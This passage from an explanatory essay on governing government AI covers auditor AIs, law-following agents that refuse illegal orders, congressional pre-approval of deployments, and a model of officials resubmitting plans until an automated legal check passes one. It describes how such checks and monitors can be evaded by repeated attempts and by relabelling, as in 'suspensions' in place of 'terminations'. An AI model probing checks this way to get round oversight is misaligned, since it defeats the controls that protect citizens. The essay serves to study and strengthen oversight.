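Repeated questions can still reveal a secret. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one person from a million, because each can halve the number of possibilities. The auditor would therefore have to limit related questions as well as hide the records.

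The committee would also need a reason to believe the answers. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) draws lessons from how courts review agencies that know more than judges do. Courts require agencies to give their true reasons, not plausible ones they thought of later. Congress could similarly give an AI auditor a narrow task and require it to record how it reached each answer. Staff with security clearance could check a sample of the answers against the original records. They would also need to check whether the agency had given the auditor all the data, because incomplete files could lead even a well-designed auditor to a wrong answer.

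### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that governments use AI agents that refuse illegal instructions. These agents would also refuse to use illegal methods to carry out lawful instructions.

The proposal responds to a gap in how the law controls officials. In one of the article's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law. If an AI agent did the same thing, the prisoner couldn't sue it because it isn't a "person" under that law, and the state may be immune. The threat of punishment would also do little to deter the AI.

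*Law-Following AI* suggests testing AI agents before a government uses them in sensitive roles, and rejecting any that score too low. It also proposes giving the agents legal duties without the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for a precedent for this in Spanish law, which recognises some entities that have no legal personality.

Models' legal ability has improved quickly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. But good exam results don't show that a model will refuse an illegal order. Forethought considers current ways of measuring lawfulness in government AI inadequate. A more relevant test would give an agent realistic orders, some of them illegal,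 and have officials press it to comply.

In the invented case, a law-following agent would compare the manager's instruction with the court order and refuse. The 4,000 people would keep their benefits, but people outside the agency might not hear about the refusal. The manager could then look for a more obedient model. *Law-Following AI* suggests that the government could run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified models, which would make switching models much harder. Nobody has yet built such a system for law-following agents.

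### Whose reading of the law should it follow?

The manager might argue that the order doesn't cover people whose cases were already under review when the court ruled. If the agency's lawyers agree, the agent needs some way to decide whether the instruction is illegal.

The agent could rely on its own judgement, but it might reach a conclusion that almost no lawyer would accept. Legal training material also leaves questions of method open, including one raised in the workshop's proceedings about whether the agent should follow a law's exact words or its purpose.

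Another option is for the agent to predict what a court would decide. This ties the agent to an institution with authority over the law, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The prediction would also need limits, so that the agent doesn't treat an action as lawful just because officials could hide the evidence or the president might issue a pardon.

The president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If government AI had to accept them, it would offer little protection against a president who wanted to break the law. If Congress required AI to reject some of them, the president might argue that the requirement was unconstitutional.

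If every dispute were left to one judge and many agencies used the same system, a single mistaken ruling could change what all of them did. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending disputes over the law that governs these systems to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

This question came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over "all lawful use" of its models. *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says no one knows what the phrase means. A contract can require AI to stay within the law without specifying who decides what the law allows.

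For the benefits system, a sensible default would be to keep paying and ask the court to clarify its order. At $1,000 a month each, paying 4,000 people for another month would cost $4 million, and the agency might not recover all of it if the manager was right. But if payments stopped, some people who wrongly lost their benefits could lose their homes. This default wouldn't suit every system, because delay can be dangerous in an emergency.

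The agent also should not treat every minor rule as absolute. The workshop's participants discussed how people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support. An agent that stopped a disability payment because of one missing signature would be following the law in a way few legislators intended. *Law-Following AI* gives priority to core constitutional and criminal law but leaves the full list for later work.

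### Approval before use

An AI system that never breaks the law could still exploit gaps in it. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes having Congress approve certain systems before the executive uses them. The name comes from the Senate's power to approve or reject the president's nominees for senior posts.

Congress would first choose "Protected Use Cases", areas of government where AI could seriously damage people's liberty and where remedies afterwards would be weak. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic use of the military. AI would be illegal in these areas unless Congress had approved it. Officials who knowingly broke the ban, and companies that knowingly helped them, could face civil or criminal penalties.

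Some uses would have approval from the start. These would include testing and development, since agencies can't propose a system they haven't been allowed to build, and probably narrower AI tools that are unlikely to replace many officials. For other uses, the process would be:

1. The agency develops and tests a prototype, keeping the relevant committees informed.
2. It sends Congress a description of the system, the test results, the planned safeguards, and the people and purposes it wants authorised.
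3. Congress negotiates changes and votes on an ordinary bill approving that system.
4. If the bill becomes law, the agency can use the system within its terms. The ban still applies to other systems.

Congress could approve security fixes in advance while forbidding the agency to adapt the software for riskier work. It could also make approval expire after a few years, or end if the agency removed a safeguard.

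Because legislators can't foresee some choices, they could examine a finished system instead of writing rules for every possible system. They could ask how it handles ambiguous orders, much as senators ask nominees about their judgement. Congress could reject a system that behaved badly in tests even if it had broken no existing rule.

The proposal would also take away the executive's advantage of acting first, because an agency could not start until Congress approved. Approval would take an ordinary law, so the proposal differs from the legislative vetoes that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. But the president would first have to sign the law creating the ban, or Congress would have to override a veto.

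This might not apply to the disability agency's system, since benefits aren't among O'Keefe's candidates. If Congress added them, it could make its approval of the system conditional on the system automatically obeying court orders. The manager's instruction would then void the approval, and anyone who knowingly kept the system running could face penalties.

O'Keefe accepts that Congress is slow, divided and short of technical staff, but thinks that leaving the executive to supervise its own AI would be worse. He proposes a Congressional AI Research Office to test systems and question the executive's evidence, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and some shared staff. The office would need to be well staffed from the start, or legislators might approve whatever an agency put in front of them.

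Party loyalty could also weaken the process if the president's party controlled both chambers. In a parliamentary country, approval might usually be a formality, so the law could instead require support from some opposition members or a favourable report from the country's auditor.

### Can the executive review reports first?

Direct reporting to Congress has already caused one constitutional dispute. A 2007 law required the Homeland Security Department's chief privacy officer to report directly to Congress. In 2008 the Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Direct Reporting Requirement in Section 802(e)(1)* concluded that officials in Homeland Security and the White House budget office could still review and comment on drafts, as long as the privacy officer was free to ignore the comments. It also said that Congress should be told if Homeland Security stopped enforcing the requirement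 on constitutional grounds.

A live report leaves no time for this kind of review. A president could argue that automatic reporting interferes with the president's power to supervise the executive branch, and might also claim executive privilege over advice in the records.

Congress could reduce the conflict by separating facts from advice. A daily count of terminations doesn't reveal what advisers told the president, so the system could send it immediately. The system could hold messages between the agency's head and the White House for a fixed time while lawyers review them. Courts might accept this more readily than automatic access to everything, but the most revealing messages would arrive late or not at all.

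### How a later government could evade the checks

In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how checks that restrain one government could help the next one abuse its power. Agencies that use AI need to check its decisions against the law, and they often do this with a fixed test that a proposed action either passes or fails. A new government can keep changing an unlawful or undemocratic plan until it passes.

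The model multiplies the chance that one attempt will pass the check and be harmful by the chance that the action will last long enough to matter. Peterson then considers how many attempts officials can make and how many parts of government they can try.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of attempts pass and are harmful, and half of those last long enough to matter, so each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. With 20 attempts in one office, the chance of at least one success is about 10%. With 20 attempts in each of ten offices, the chance rises to about 63%. A rule limiting each of the ten offices to five attempts would lower it to about 22%. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, officials could learn from each failure and reuse a successful trick elsewhere, so the risk could be higher.

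In the benefits case, a new government might discover that the system blocks "terminations" but not "temporary suspensions". It could then suspend thousands of people's benefits indefinitely, and a complete record would show that every decision had passed the check.

As a government AI decides more cases, it can become easier to learn how those cases are checked. Suppose an agency's staff can review 50,000 difficult cases a year. If its AI decides a million cases, the agency can send 5% to staff. If the AI decides two million, the agency can send only 2.5%, so it has to settle more cases with fixed rules. Peterson finds that early standardisation can reduce abuse by exposing obvious violations, but that further standardisation may eventually do more to help officials find ways around the rules.

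Peterson separates changes that make decisions easier for overseers to examine, which reduce the risk in the model, from changes that make the check more predictable for officials, which increase it. The risk is therefore not a reason for governments to keep fewer records. Agencies could limit how many versions of a plan officials can submit, keep the people who run the check separate from those who carry out the plan, and give courts a quick way to reverse harmful decisions. They could also send auditors every rejected version. If officials submitted 19 rejected versions before one passed, the auditor would have good reason to look closely at the one that passed.

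Peterson's result depends on the law leaving enough grey areas to exploit. If clearer rules removed those areas quickly, standardisation could keep reducing the risk. The paper offers no evidence from real governments, but researchers could test its prediction. After a change of government, disputed actions that pass official checks should become more common in agencies with widespread automated decisions and stable, reusable tests. They should be less common where officials can't see why the system rejected their earlier attempts.
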